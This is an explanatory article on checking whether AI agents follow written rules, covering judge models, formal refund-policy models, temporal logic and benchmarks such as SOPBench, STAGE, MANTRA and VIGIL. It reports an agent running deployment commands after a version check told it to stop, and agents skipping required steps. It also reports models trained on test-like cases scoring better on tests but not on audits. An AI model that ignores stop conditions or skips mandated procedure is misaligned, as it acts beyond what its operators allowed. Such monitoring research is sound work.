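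These requests were meant to be difficult, and all three judges are now old. A newer study suggests that judges still differ in strictness, but that this matters less for comparing models. Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, extracted 1,003 obligations from eleven documents, including the Model Spec, Claude's constitution and several financial regulations, and tested eight models on those that an AI system could obey or break in a single reply or tool call. Two more judges, from other companies, then graded the same stored replies. The models' ranking stayed the same, but one model's score varied by as much as 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1. Such a score can help a buyer choose between two models, but it is a poor basis for requiring a model to reach a fixed score such as 0.9.

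### Contradictions in the rules

Sometimes no judge can be right because the rules contradict each other. *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) presents VeriSpec, a tool that searches for such contradictions. The researchers applied it to the Model Spec of 18 August 2026, before the reorganisation.

VeriSpec splits the document into 405 rules, still in English. Each rule has an authority level, a precondition $P$ that determines when it applies, and a postcondition $Q$ that the reply must then meet. Two rules at the same level are inconsistent if there is a situation $s$ in which both apply and no reply $b$ satisfies both:

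$$\exists s:\; P_1(s) \wedge P_2(s) \wedge \neg\exists b:\,\bigl(Q_1(s,b) \wedge Q_2(s,b)\bigr)$$

Conflicts between levels don't count, since the chain of command resolves them. Conflicts also don't count if an example or exception elsewhere in the document resolves them.

The rules form more than 80,000 pairs, so the tool groups related rules into 32 clusters, and a language model, Claude Opus 5, examines each cluster five times. To report an inconsistency, the model must describe a concrete situation, argue that no reply would satisfy both rules, and explain why nothing else in the Spec resolves the conflict. It reported 13 inconsistencies, and two reviewers confirmed five. When Xie and colleagues stopped requiring these arguments, the model reported 221 candidates, of which only three held up. OpenAI's developers responded positively to the five confirmed inconsistencies and began internal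 discussions. The October version of the Spec may have removed some of these inconsistencies.

In the team's main example, a user pastes in some code, asks for explanatory comments, and wants only code back. The code contains a syntax error, such as a missing bracket. One rule forbids the model from changing anything in a text that the user didn't ask it to change. Another requires that code meant for use "should typically be executable with no syntax errors". The code won't run unless the model adds the bracket, which is a change the user didn't request. Both rules are at user level, so the chain of command doesn't determine which takes priority.

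A program could check the first rule by stripping the comments from the reply and comparing the rest with the original, and the second by running a parser to look for syntax errors. If the original doesn't parse, no reply can pass both checks, so a formal version of the two rules would have exposed the conflict immediately. But the second rule contains "typically", which on an ordinary reading allows exceptions, and broken code that the user wants left alone could be one of them. The model could keep the error and point it out in one of the comments it was asked to write. Whether the Spec contradicts itself here therefore depends on "typically", which someone translating the rules into logic might well drop.

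### The case for prose

Xie and colleagues kept the rules in English for this reason. They argue that a document like the Model Spec relies on the differences between "may", "should" and "must", and on permissions, defaults and exceptions, all of which formal languages oversimplify. Translators also make mistakes on these points.

The objection is weaker for some of these words than for others. "May" is easy to formalise with a loose specification. Formal languages can also express exceptions and priorities if the author can list them. In Cedar, for example, a forbidding policy overrides a permitting one. "Should" is much harder because it means doing something unless there is a good reason not to, and nobody can list every good reason in advance. Scoring with judges can also blur the distinction between "should" and "must". Rhodes and Singer give a rule a weight of 5 or 1.5 according to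 its modal verb, so a "should" counts in the total as a "must" with a lower weight, although their judge can still excuse a justified departure.

Open-ended situations are similarly difficult. OpenAI compares the Model Spec to a written constitution, which can't anticipate every case and needs interpretation and rulings. One statement in the Model Spec told models to try to prevent imminent harm, but to give only generic advice with a disclaimer. In SpecEval, the judges failed models that explained how to perform CPR, even though this could save a life. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that the judges followed the letter of the statement over its spirit. A program written from the same statement would have made that mistake every time, whereas a better judge might not.

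People also have to be able to read the rules. OpenAI writes the Model Spec mainly for people, including users and policymakers, so that they can tell whether a surprising behaviour is intended and argue for a change. Chan gives the example of parents deciding whether a child should use a model. Few parents could make that decision from a document like the 386-page formal specification of TCP.

Finally, models may learn more from reasons than from rules. Anthropic trained older Claude models on documents about the constitution, on good answers to difficult questions, and with reinforcement learning in varied environments. Each step reduced misbehaviour in tests designed to provoke it in situations unlike the training. Training directly on cases like the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. If this holds for newer models, training only on a list of checkable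 rules could produce a model that behaves well only where those rules apply.

### Where a program and a judge compete

Two of these arguments leave the method of checking open. A company can publish its rules in prose, train its models on the reasons behind them, and still use a program to check what an agent did. The program would give the same verdict on the same trace every time, an outsider could run it again, and anyone who disputed the verdict could find the line of code responsible. It would also cover situations that nobody wrote a rubric for. It could still be wrong, as the Sail model sometimes was, but its errors would be easier to track down. When the judges in the stress test disagreed, there was often no way to tell who was right.

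How much a program can take over depends on the rule:

| Rule | A program can decide | A reader has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Get approval for refunds over $200 | Whether the log contains an approval for this refund | Nothing |
| Add comments but leave the code alone | Whether anything except the comments changed | Whether the user wanted only comments |
| Write the tobacco business plan without moralising | Whether the model sent a reply | Whether the reply moralises |
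| Prefer reversible actions | Whether the agent deleted or sent anything, and whether it asked first | Whether the task justified it |

Using a judge model to check the refund approval adds expense and disagreement but nothing useful, while a program can check almost nothing in the tobacco plan. Chan notes that it is easier to assess whether a model never produces certain content than whether it balanced two principles well. But companies don't always use the easier checks. According to Chan, OpenAI's report on GPT-5.3 Codex, a coding agent, discusses destructive actions but doesn't clearly test whether the agent pauses for approval when it should. A program could check that if the log records approvals and the company has decided which actions need one.

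The choice between a program and a judge model is hardest for rules such as "prefer reversible actions". A company could replace this rule with a list of actions that always require approval. Verdicts would then be predictable, but the agent would have to ask before deleting a temporary file it had just created, and it could do serious damage with an action missing from the list. A judge model could handle both cases sensibly, but another judge might disagree with it. Under either approach, pressure to show good results could distort the rules. Chan worries that developers who have to report adherence will make their rules vague or drop the difficult ones, and a company that relied on programs would be tempted to keep only the rules that a program could check.

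The company can also divide the work between the program and the judges. The program could let the agent delete files it created, require approval for deleting anything else, and send a judge only the actions that fit neither description. The judges would still disagree, but about far fewer actions, and each disagreement would show the company a case that the written rule hadn't covered.

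## Writing an agent's task as a model that runs

Before a program can decide whether an agent may pay a refund, someone has to write down what the decision depends on. A simple model for this purpose has five parts:

$$M = (S,\; s_0,\; C,\; \mathit{pre},\; \mathit{eff})$$

$S$ is the set of states. A state records everything the rules depend on, such as which customers have passed an identity check and how much the shop has refunded. A run starts in the initial state $s_0$. $C$ is the set of tool calls, each with its arguments. The precondition $\mathit{pre}(s,c)$ is true if the rules allow call $c$ in state $s$, and the effect $\mathit{eff}(s,c,r)$ is the new state after the tool returns result $r$. The allowed actions in state $s$ are $A(s) = \{c \in C : \mathit{pre}(s,c)\}$.

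To check a trace, a program starts in $s_0$, evaluates the first call's precondition, applies the call's effect and moves on to the next call. The model allows the trace if each call's precondition was true when the agent made that call.

### The refund policy in pseudocode

Here `needs` is the precondition and `o` is an order:

```
start
    verified = {}
    paid[o] = 0, approved[o] = 0 for every order
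    price[o], delivered[o], requested[o] from the shop's records

check_identity(o) returns ok
    needs   nothing
    effect  if ok, add o to verified

lookup_order(o)
    needs   o in verified
    effect  nothing

ask_supervisor(o, total) returns ok
    needs   nothing
    effect  if ok, approved[o] = total

pay_refund(o, amount)
    needs   o in verified
            requested[o] - delivered[o] <= 30 days
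            amount > 0
            paid[o] + amount <= price[o]
            paid[o] + amount <= max(200, approved[o])
    effect  paid[o] = paid[o] + amount
```

The prose left several decisions open. This model counts the 30 days up to the customer's request, applies both money limits to the total refunded on an order, and ties each approval to one order and one total. It also requires an identity check before a payment. Rule 1 required the check only before opening an order, so an agent could have paid without a check if it never opened the order.

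Suppose a customer requests an $80 refund on order A173, which cost $80 and arrived 12 days earlier. The identity check succeeds, so A173 is added to `verified` and the agent may open the order. The agent then calls `pay_refund(A173, 80)`. The model allows the call because 12 days is within the limit and the $80 total is below $200 and doesn't exceed the order's price. It then sets `paid` to 80. It would reject any further refund on this order because the total would exceed the price.

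Another customer wants $250 back on order B208, which cost $250 and arrived 29 days before the request. This agent tries to pay in two parts:

| Call | Deciding condition | Verdict | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| `check_identity(B208)`, succeeds | None | Allowed | B208 in `verified` |
| `lookup_order(B208)` | B208 is in `verified` | Allowed | Unchanged |
| `pay_refund(B208, 150)` | 150 ≤ 200 | Allowed | `paid` = 150 |
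| `pay_refund(B208, 100)` | 250 > 200, no approval | Violation | `paid` = 250 |

The checker applies the effect of the last call even though it was a violation, because the money has gone and later checks have to start from the real total. If the agent had first asked a supervisor to approve $250, and the supervisor had agreed two days later, a single payment of $250 would have passed.

Rule 5 doesn't fit this model. The shop could add a `send_refusal` call whose precondition is that the stated reason is true, but courtesy depends on the wording of a message, and the state has no variable for that. Rule 4 fits only in part, because a precondition can allow the agent to pick a refund for review but can't specify how often it should do so.

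Preconditions also can't require the agent to pay a refund that is due. For that, the model needs a condition on the final state, for example that `paid` equals the amount requested whenever the customer was entitled to it.

### Stating "identity before order" two ways

The pseudocode is an operational specification: it describes the task as a machine that moves from state to state. It expresses "identity before order" in two places, the effect of `check_identity` and the precondition of `lookup_order`. A declarative specification states a condition on the whole trace instead. In linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events, the same rule is one line for each order $o$:

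$$\neg\,\mathit{lookup}(o)\;\;\mathsf{W}\;\;\mathit{identified}(o)$$

$\mathsf{W}$ means "weak until". In *Property Pattern Mappings for LTL*, $p\,\mathsf{W}\,q$ is true if $p$ holds forever or if $p$ holds until $q$ happens. The agent therefore may not open the order before an identity check succeeds, and may never open it if none does. The stronger operator $\mathsf{U}$ also requires $q$ to happen eventually. With $\mathsf{U}$, a conversation where the customer only asked about opening hours would break the rule, because the agent never checked the customer's identity.

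This rule is an example of precedence, one of the recurring patterns that Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett introduced in *Patterns in Property Specifications for Finite-State Verification*. The *Precedence Property Pattern* describes the first event as a necessary precondition for the second. Precedence is easy to confuse with response, in which one event must be followed by another. The *Response Property Pattern* notes that the two are not equivalent, since response allows the second event to occur without the first. "Every payment is preceded by an approval" protects the shop, whereas "every payment is followed by an approval" would allow a payment before any approval.

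The formula is much shorter than the pseudocode, and a shop can add or remove it without changing the other rules, but it may not be easier to read. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) reports several misconceptions about what such formulas mean, found through four rounds of surveys and interviews with researchers and learners. A programmer can usually follow the pseudocode without training, but has to look in two places to see why the identity check comes first.

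Arithmetic is easier to express in the operational form. Basic temporal logic treats each event as true or false, so it can't add up two refunds. A separate program would have to keep the total and report an event such as "limit exceeded", and that program would already contain much of the operational model. Actions that undo earlier ones are also easier to handle in the operational form. If the shop adds a logout action, its effect is to remove the order from `verified`, whereas the formula above would still accept a lookup after the customer had logged out.

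The two forms also handle omissions differently. If the shop gives its agent a new `send_voucher` tool and the list of formulas doesn't mention vouchers, the agent is allowed to send any number of vouchers. The operational model has no entry for the tool, so the checker can reject the call or stop and report the gap. The operational model is therefore more work to maintain, but harder to leave incomplete by accident.

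### SOPBench: prose for the agent, code for the oracle

The closest built example is *SOPBench* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for customer-service agents with standard operating procedures for seven areas, including a bank, a library and a hotel. An earlier version, *AgentOrca* (2025), describes the design. The agent works in a "prompt system", where it has the tools and reads the rules in prose. A parallel "program system" has the same tools and starts from the same database, but enforces the rules in code and serves as the oracle.

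For example, the bank's `transfer_funds` tool requires that both account holders exist, that the customer has logged in and entered an administrator password, and that the balance covers the amount. When a customer asks for a transfer, the benchmark makes three checks:

- **Permitted actions.** Whenever the agent calls a service tool, the program evaluates the conditions for that call. Transferring $500 from an account that holds $300 is a violation.
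- **Final database state.** The agent's database must match the oracle's. If the transfer was permissible and the agent refused it, the databases differ, so this check covers the duty to act that preconditions leave out.
- **Order of steps.** A graph records which checks must come before which actions. An agent that makes a valid transfer without looking at the balance fails here, although the money ended up in the right place.

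A test case passes only if it passes all three checks. The refund model above has no check like the last one for order details, so an agent that guessed the price and paid $80 without opening order A173 would still satisfy the model.

The researchers also use the rules to generate tests. To book a driving test, for instance, a customer must be over 16, be eligible for the test and have chosen a valid time. The generator selects which of these conditions hold, and GPT-4o writes a matching request and database, at an average cost of 1.4 cents per case. The software then runs the case to confirm that it has the intended outcome. The first version had 663 cases in five areas, and the later version has more than 900 cases and 167 tools.

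The most recent published scores, in *FM SO.P* by Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), are 76.1 per cent for OpenAI's o4-mini-high, 67.2 per cent for GPT-4.1 and 54.3 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Huang and colleagues' own 32-billion-parameter model, trained on procedures, reached 48.3 per cent. The leading models in the table all date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably score higher. The kinds of error may change less. In the first version, agents rarely called a tool incorrectly and most often failed by taking steps in the wrong order or leaving them out. Irrelevant rules made this worse. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 49 per cent of cases with the full list of tools and rules, and 73 per cent when it saw only the relevant ones. In healthcare, a simulated customer who kept pressing for forbidden actions cut the model's pass rate from 51 to 26 per cent.

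Newer models still skip steps. *CXBench* (2026) tested seven models on 120 customer-service tasks each. Of the 840 runs, 582 reached the right outcome, but only 116 also followed the required process. DeepSeek V4 Flash beat GPT-5.4 on outcomes, 77.5 to 64.2 per cent, but GPT-5.4 did better when process counted too, 20.8 to 13.3 per cent. A judge model contributes to these grades, so part of the gap between the two measures could reflect the judge's strictness. Even so, a tester who looked only at outcomes would have ranked these two models in the wrong order for a business that needs its procedures followed.

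SOPBench avoids two problems that a real company would face. Its designers wrote the prose and the code together, so they never had to work out what an existing policy meant. Each case also has one correct final database, and checking for a single correct result wouldn't work for a rule that allows many outcomes, such as "never above the price paid". Li and colleagues also acknowledge that they cover mainly conditions a program can track, and that real procedures may contain others that are harder to code.

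### Letting the model drive the agent

*STAGE* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), from a team at the Canadian bank BMO, uses coded rules to direct the agent, whereas SOPBench uses them only to judge it. The team turns a written policy into a graph in which each node is a small task with the relevant part of the policy, a few tools and a fixed format for the result. A language model helps to draft the graph, and the team reviews and freezes it before any case runs. An ordinary program, the coordinator, then gives the agent one node at a time, checks the format of the result, and chooses the next node from those the graph permits.

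A refund agent built this way would receive the identity check as its first task and wouldn't have the order tool until the check was finished. It could still misjudge whether a photograph showed a damaged lamp, but it couldn't skip a step by forgetting the policy.

Luo and colleagues compared STAGE with an ordinary agent that received the whole policy at once. They tested up to four inexpensive models on each of five workflows, for 18 comparisons in total. Their main measure was the share of cases that an agent completed correctly in all three runs. STAGE improved it in every comparison, by 7.5 to 66 percentage points. The smallest gain came on a task from *SOP-Bench* (2025), an Amazon benchmark unrelated to the similarly named SOPBench. The largest came on the bank's own procedure for disputed payments, where Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 24 to 90 per cent.

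Two further experiments kept the graph but removed one feature at a time:

| Share of cases correct in all three runs (%) | STAGE | Whole policy at every node | Model chooses the next node |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telecom support, GPT-5.6 Luna | 92.5 | 70.0 | 45.0 |
| Telecom support, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.5 | 25.0 | 20.0 |
| Disputed payments, GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.0 | 64.0 | 84.0 |
| Disputed payments, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.0 | 16.0 | 34.0 |

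Both features matter, and which matters more depends on the case. The harm from showing the whole policy is consistent with the SOPBench result with irrelevant tools. It also fits the hypothesis in *One Step at a Time* (2026) that agents fail at procedures mainly because their instructions aren't specific enough, and less because the procedures are complex. More capable models may handle a long policy better, so the gains could be smaller for them.

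The weakness of this design is that it depends on the graph being correct. Luo and colleagues point out that if the reviewers miss an error in the graph, STAGE will carry out the wrong procedure every time. A tester who used the same graph as the oracle would pass every one of those runs. Luo and colleagues also haven't measured how much work it takes to write a graph or keep it up to date. Outsiders can't repeat the tests on the two banking workflows because the policies and cases are proprietary.

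### Checking a workflow before any run

A program can also search a fixed graph for mistakes without running the agent. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) extracts such graphs automatically from four popular agent frameworks. Some of its checks concern only the shape of the graph. In one example, a developer adds a step that drafts replies to ordinary emails but forgets to connect it to the step that sends the replies. Agentproof finds the dead end and prints the path that leads to it, while a test would reveal it only if someone happened to send an ordinary email.

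For other checks, the program turns each temporal rule into a small automaton. For "identity before order", the automaton would start in "unchecked", move to "checked" at the identity step, and report a violation if an order lookup came first. The program then explores every reachable pair of graph node and automaton state. If the lookup node is reachable while the automaton is still in "unchecked", some path through the workflow breaks the rule. A graph with $|V|$ nodes and an automaton with $|Q|$ states have at most $|V| \cdot |Q|$ such pairs, so the search is fast. The checks of a graph's shape took about a tenth of a second for 5,000 nodes.

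Agentproof's rule language can't state this example directly. It offers "never", "followed by" and "until", but it can't negate an event inside "until", so a developer would have to label every event other than an order lookup and require that label until the identity check. The omission causes trouble in one of the paper's example policies, "deploy approval", which requires an approval after software goes live. Under the paper's definition of "followed by", the policy is violated only if a second deployment comes before the approval, so a single deployment that nobody ever approved would pass. A separate check does capture approval in advance, by confirming that every path to a sensitive tool passes through a human. Xavier and colleagues conclude that all 15 of their example policies fit the language, but they wrote both the policies and the language, and they acknowledge this bias.

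Even that check would work poorly for rule 3 because the search ignores refund amounts. The refund workflow needs a direct path to payment for small refunds and another through the supervisor for large ones, but the search would report the direct path as a violation. It also treats a visit to the identity step as a completed check, whether or not the customer passed.

The researchers tested Agentproof on 18 workflows that they wrote and seeded with typical defects. It found structural defects in 5 and a missing human approval step in 10, although some of those arguably didn't need one. These counts show that the tool can detect such defects, but they don't measure how common the defects are. In one workflow, it found a missing review step that ten random simulated runs had not exposed.

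An agent that chooses its tools freely has no fixed graph to search. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, 2026) therefore has the agent write a complete plan first. A program translates the plan into a graph and checks it before the agent calls any tool. If the check fails, it produces a counterexample that the agent can use to repair the plan. *Lean4Agent* (2026) gives each step of a workflow a precondition and a postcondition, and verifies that earlier steps establish what later ones need. This verification assumes that the language model does each step correctly, which a conformance test would have to check.

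### Whether a complete model is just another agent

If a model covered every situation and always allowed exactly one action, the shop could run the model instead of the agent. Writing the model would be as hard as building the agent, and the test would be pointless.

For most tasks, though, checking whether an action is allowed is easier than choosing a good one. A short program can check whether a chess move is legal, but not whether it is good. Language models sometimes make illegal moves, and these accounted for 78 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Flash's losses in one chess competition, according to Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2026) in *AutoHarness*. The researchers had the same model write code to check the legality of moves in 145 text games, improving the code after each round of errors. This took 14.5 rounds on average, and the finished checkers let through no illegal moves in any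 game. Writing code that played the whole game took 89.4 rounds on average, and the researchers tried this only for 16 single-player games. The two averages aren't strictly comparable, because the playing code also had to improve its score, but the difference is in the expected direction.

The same experiment gives the objection some support. On those 16 games, the playing programs earned a higher average reward than GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort, 0.870 against 0.844, and cost almost nothing to run. When rules and goals are this clear, a company may be better off with ordinary code. In the refund task, for example, once the agent has identified the order and the amount, the shop could let a program decide whether to pay, much as a program decides what comes next in STAGE.

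The model leaves out the rest of the task. The five conditions on `pay_refund` don't determine which of three orders an angry customer means, or whether $45 is a fair offer for a scratched table. The model only has to check that $45 is within the limit. This advantage disappears when the action is itself a piece of writing. Lou and colleagues excluded nine games in which players make their moves in free text, such as Mafia and Codenames, and a courteous refusal is hard to model for the same reason.

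## Translating written rules and finding errors in the model

The refund policy has only five rules, so a programmer can write its model by hand. Real manuals run to thousands of words, and their rules refer to one another. A person or language model translating one has to pick out the clauses that a program can decide, match their wording to tool calls and recorded facts, and settle whatever the text leaves open. Each of these steps can introduce errors.

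### How a rule goes wrong in translation

A translator can miss a precondition that the manual states elsewhere. The data company Databricks publishes "skills", packages of instructions that an agent loads when it needs them. The core skill tells the agent to stop at once if the Databricks command-line tool is missing or older than version 0.292.0. The skills for deploying software use the same tool but don't repeat the rule. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which the agent's check didn't confirm a recent enough version and the agent ran the commands anyway. A model translated from only the deployment skill would allow this.

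A translated rule can also have the wrong scope. In another example, a specification restricted bulk calendar changes. The language model that translated it left out "bulk", so the resulting rule flagged an agent that had moved a single appointment.

The hardest errors to notice come from choices the translator doesn't know they are making. For example, a translator may count the refund policy's 30 days up to the payment and never realise that the shop meant up to the request, because the code looks equally definite either way. Dantas and colleagues describe tools that ask the user when a requirement is ambiguous, which reduces such errors but doesn't eliminate them.

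People will probably complain about false alarms if a rule is too strict, but when a rule is too lenient, the program reports no violation and nobody has a reason to look for the error. Dantas and colleagues call this false assurance.

### Where "24.8 to 34.2 per cent" comes from

Dantas and colleagues consider specification the bottleneck in verifying agents. Their main evidence comes from *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024), which reports that, on one benchmark, only 24.8 to 34.2 per cent of translations into the planning language PDDL kept their meaning. PDDL defines actions by preconditions and effects, much as the refund model does.

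Planetarium uses three toy worlds, in which robots stack blocks, carry balls between rooms or paint floor tiles. A language model reads a description of a starting position and a goal, such as turning every stack of blocks upside down, and writes both in PDDL. A program then converts the translation and the correct answer into graphs of objects and facts, and checks whether the graphs match, ignoring differences in object names. Of GPT-4o's translations, 96.1 per cent were valid PDDL and 94.4 per cent described a solvable problem, but only 24.8 per cent described the right problem. Gemma 2 27B, an open model from Google, reached 34.2 per cent after the researchers trained it on the task. The range of 24.8 to 34.2 per cent therefore comes from two results, one from each of these 2024 models.

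In many of the errors, the models declared object types that these versions of the worlds don't use. Accuracy rose considerably when the researchers ignored these declarations.

Two later studies tested newer models. Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, had GPT-4.1-mini translate problems from Planetarium and from AutoPlanBench, a collection that includes versions of the same three worlds, and gave it up to two chances to repair each translation. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, asked employees of their company to write 90 goals for video-game tests and other planning tasks, and had six models from 2025 translate them.

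| Model | What it translated | Correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Planetarium: start and goal | 24.8 |
| Gemma 2 27B, trained on the task | Planetarium: start and goal | 34.2 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Planetarium: start and goal | 26.7 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, shown one example | Planetarium: start and goal | 41.7 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | AutoPlanBench, same worlds | 84.2 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, shown one example | AutoPlanBench, same worlds | 71.4 |
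| Six models of 2025 | Goals only | 92 to 96 |

The same model scored 26.7 per cent on Planetarium and 84.2 per cent on AutoPlanBench, probably because of how the descriptions are written. AutoPlanBench's templates spell out every fact, while many of Planetarium's descriptions only summarise the situation and leave the model to work out the rest. Balyo and colleagues' task is also easier, because the models had to supply only the goal.

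Newer models can do much better, at least on easier versions of the task. Rosa and colleagues also ran GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and found that these models' translations often passed every automatic test but matched the reference answer less reliably. The gap was widest on problems with numbers and durations, which refund rules also contain. On those problems, GPT-4.1-mini with one example passed the automatic tests in 73.3 per cent of cases and matched the reference answer in 6.7 per cent. However, the comparison with the reference answer is very strict and can reject a correct translation that is written differently.

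All three studies gave the model the actions, with their preconditions and effects, already written in PDDL. Someone translating a manual has to write those definitions, so none of the studies measured how well models translate rules.

### MANTRA: two translations and a solver

A real manual comes without a correct translation to compare against. Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MANTRA*, have a language model translate it twice, in two different forms, and search for disagreements. Their software works in five steps:

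1. It splits the manual into passages, links those that refer to each other, and selects two to four of them with the tools they involve.
2. GPT-5.4 invents a scenario, which consists of a request to an agent and the relevant facts.
3. GPT-5.4 writes checks for this scenario. A check can require or forbid a tool call, or require one call to come before another.
4. In a separate call, GPT-5.4 writes a world model of the same passages, with state variables and a precondition and effect for each tool.
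5. An ordinary program turns the checks and the world model into logical formulas. Z3, a solver that looks for values that make formulas true, then searches for traces of up to 16 calls on which they disagree.

In one scenario, an employee called Maya Torres needs a monitor, and the company has one in stock. The manual tells the agent to check the inventory and then assign a warehouse picker to fetch the monitor. The first version of the checks required both calls but didn't specify their order, while the world model made checking the inventory a precondition for assigning a picker.

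The forward query looks for traces that pass the checks but break the world model:

$$C \wedge W_{\text{rest}} \wedge \neg W_{\text{pre}}$$

$C$ means that the trace passes every check, $W_{\text{pre}}$ means that it satisfies the preconditions of the tools named in the checks, and $W_{\text{rest}}$ means that it obeys the rest of the world model. Without $W_{\text{rest}}$, the solver could return a trace that breaks the model in some irrelevant way. For Maya Torres's monitor, the solver returned a trace in which the agent assigned the picker before checking the inventory. The software added a check on the order of these two steps, and the trace no longer passed.

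The backward query looks for checks that forbid too much. For each check $c_j$, it asks whether the world model allows a trace that passes all the other checks and fails only this one:

$$W \wedge \neg c_j \wedge \bigwedge_{k \neq j} c_k$$

Suppose the monitor's checks also forbade the agent from consulting the legacy portal, which the manual requires only before a new purchase. The solver could return a trace in which the agent checks the inventory, consults the portal and assigns the picker. The world model allows this trace, and only the extra check rejects it. If the manual doesn't forbid the unnecessary look-up, the check should be removed.

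As with the two RISC-V simulators, a disagreement doesn't show which side is wrong. GPT-5.4 decides that too. It first considers whether one mistake in the world model explains conflicts in several scenarios, and if not, it repairs the checks. After five rounds, any remaining conflict can go to a person, who sees the trace and the relevant passages. The backward query depends heavily on this judgment, because it can also flag correct checks. A world model made of preconditions allows an agent to do nothing, so if the only check requires the agent to create a purchase order, the solver will always find a trace that fails it.

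Anand and colleagues generated 703 cases from manuals in six domains. Only 297 passed both queries, and the researchers removed 12 of those for practical faults, such as a check that required an exact string. That left 285 cases, or 41 per cent of the total. The share kept was 71 per cent for an airline's customer-service policy and 26 per cent for a cabin-safety manual of 16,644 words. The rejected cases probably include many of the harder rules, so a benchmark built this way may be easier than the manual it came from.

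The method can't detect a misreading that both translations share. This is a serious concern because the same language model wrote both from the same text. If GPT-5.4 translated "30 days" as ending at the payment both times, the checks, the world model and the solver would all agree. Anand and colleagues inspected every automatically validated case and found no shared misreading. This is encouraging, but the 297 cases come from only six manuals, and up to four cases share a world model, so they amount to far fewer than 297 independent tests. A reader who finds the same interpretation natural could also miss the ambiguity. Using a different company's model for one translation would help, though two models can make the same mistake.

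The researchers then ran six models on the finished benchmark, five times per task. Missing calls accounted for 76 per cent of the failed checks. This fits earlier findings that agents skip steps, but a check that required an unnecessary call would produce the same kind of failure.

### Critics for Cedar policies, and rules marked "unsupported"

*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) uses critics instead of a second translation. Gemini 3 Pro translates an agent's instructions and policy into Cedar, Amazon's authorization language. A "hard critic", made of ordinary programs, checks the syntax, confirms that the rules refer to real tools and arguments, and looks for rules that contradict each other or can never have an effect. Its role is roughly the same as VeriSpec's, but it checks code instead of prose. A "soft critic", another language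 model, compares the result with the original text. Gemini then revises its translation in response to both critics.

Mondl and colleagues tried this on a policy of 88 rules for an agent that handles medical records. The generated policies cover more than the 23 rules that an earlier team had coded by hand. When the researchers replayed recorded runs of the agent, Cedar blocked 94 to 100 per cent of those in which the agent tried to change a record. This rate doesn't measure translation accuracy, since a policy that forbade every change would score 100 per cent. The rate was 100 per cent on tasks designed to provoke violations, but almost as high on ordinary ones. Two rules, which require the agent to restate the patient's identity and to get confirmation before any change, fired 416 times each and probably explain much of the blocking. The written policy may well require this much blocking,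 but the researchers didn't test whether an agent could still do its job.

The soft critic is the only part of this method that compares the meaning of the code with the meaning of the text, and such critics can be unreliable. Rosa and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini as a critic and reviewed 24 of its verdicts by hand. It was right in 13 cases, which is close to chance. It accepted three unfaithful translations and rejected eight faithful ones. A stronger model would probably do better.

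VIGIL limits what the translator may write. It first reads a run and lists the actions, argument names and values that occur in it. Claude Opus 4.6 then translates the skill's rules using this vocabulary and a few fixed forms, such as "A only after B". A program checks every rule and reports those it can't connect to the run as unsupported. These limits matter because language models tend to produce a translation even when no correct one exists. Half of the goals in Balyo and colleagues' test had no correct translation, and with early versions of the prompt, the models invented translations for many of them. After the researchers added examples of good reasons to refuse, each model invented translations for two to four of these 45 goals.

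Li and colleagues tested VIGIL on 152 human-labelled runs. It detected 69 of the 72 runs with violations, a recall of 95.8 per cent, and raised false alarms on 8 of the other 80. Its precision, the share of alarms that were correct, was 89.6 per cent. When the same language model read the whole trace and judged it directly, it detected only 48 violations, with 5 false alarms. Translating the rules and leaving the verdict to a solver was clearly better here. The two methods did about equally well on AgentDojo, a public benchmark where most violations can be seen in a single call.

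These figures measure how often the verdicts were right, but a faulty translation can still give the right verdict on a particular run. The researchers excluded runs whose specification was ambiguous, so the results don't cover silent choices. VIGIL also translated the rules again for every run in these tests, so a person who reviewed one translation would have no guarantee that the next was the same unless the company stored the approved version and reused it.

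### Reviewing traces on which the readings differ

A shop manager who can't read pseudocode can still decide whether a particular refund was proper. The most useful examples are those on which plausible readings of the policy disagree. Rules 2 and 3 left three questions open: when the 30 days end, and whether each of the two money limits applies to a single refund or to the total. With two plausible answers to each, there are eight possible models, but the manager only has to judge three traces:

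- A customer asks for $80 on day 29 and the agent pays on day 31.
- The agent pays two refunds of $60 on an $80 order.
- The agent pays two refunds of $150 on a $300 order without approval.

Each trace depends on only one of the questions, so the three answers together identify one of the eight possible models. A solver can find such traces if someone writes down the competing readings. The manager should answer before seeing the model's verdict, because the verdict might influence the decision.

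### Planting errors to test the examples

Reviewing examples helps only if they would expose a mistake. To find out, a tester can damage the model deliberately and see whether any verdict changes, much as Taylor recommends planting faults in a chip design. The `pay_refund` call in the refund model has five conditions. The worked examples for orders A173 and B208 would reveal the removal of only one of them:

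| Condition removed | Do A173 and B208 reveal it? | A trace that would |
|---|---|---|
| Identity check | No | $80 refund with no identity check |
| 30-day limit | No | Request on day 31 |
| Amount above zero | No | Refund of $0 |
| Price limit | No | $81 refund on an $80 order |
| Approval above $200 | Yes | The split refund on B208 |

Smaller errors need more precise examples to catch them. If someone wrote "less than 30 days" instead of "at most 30 days", only a request on exactly day 30 would expose the error. Planting errors can't help find a rule that the translator left out and the tester never thought of.

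### Proving simple properties

A proof covers every trace the model allows, rather than the single trace in an example. For the refund model, we can prove that the total refunded on an order never exceeds its price. This holds at the start, when `paid` is zero. Only `pay_refund` changes `paid`, and its precondition requires the new total to be at most the price, so the property also holds after every allowed call.

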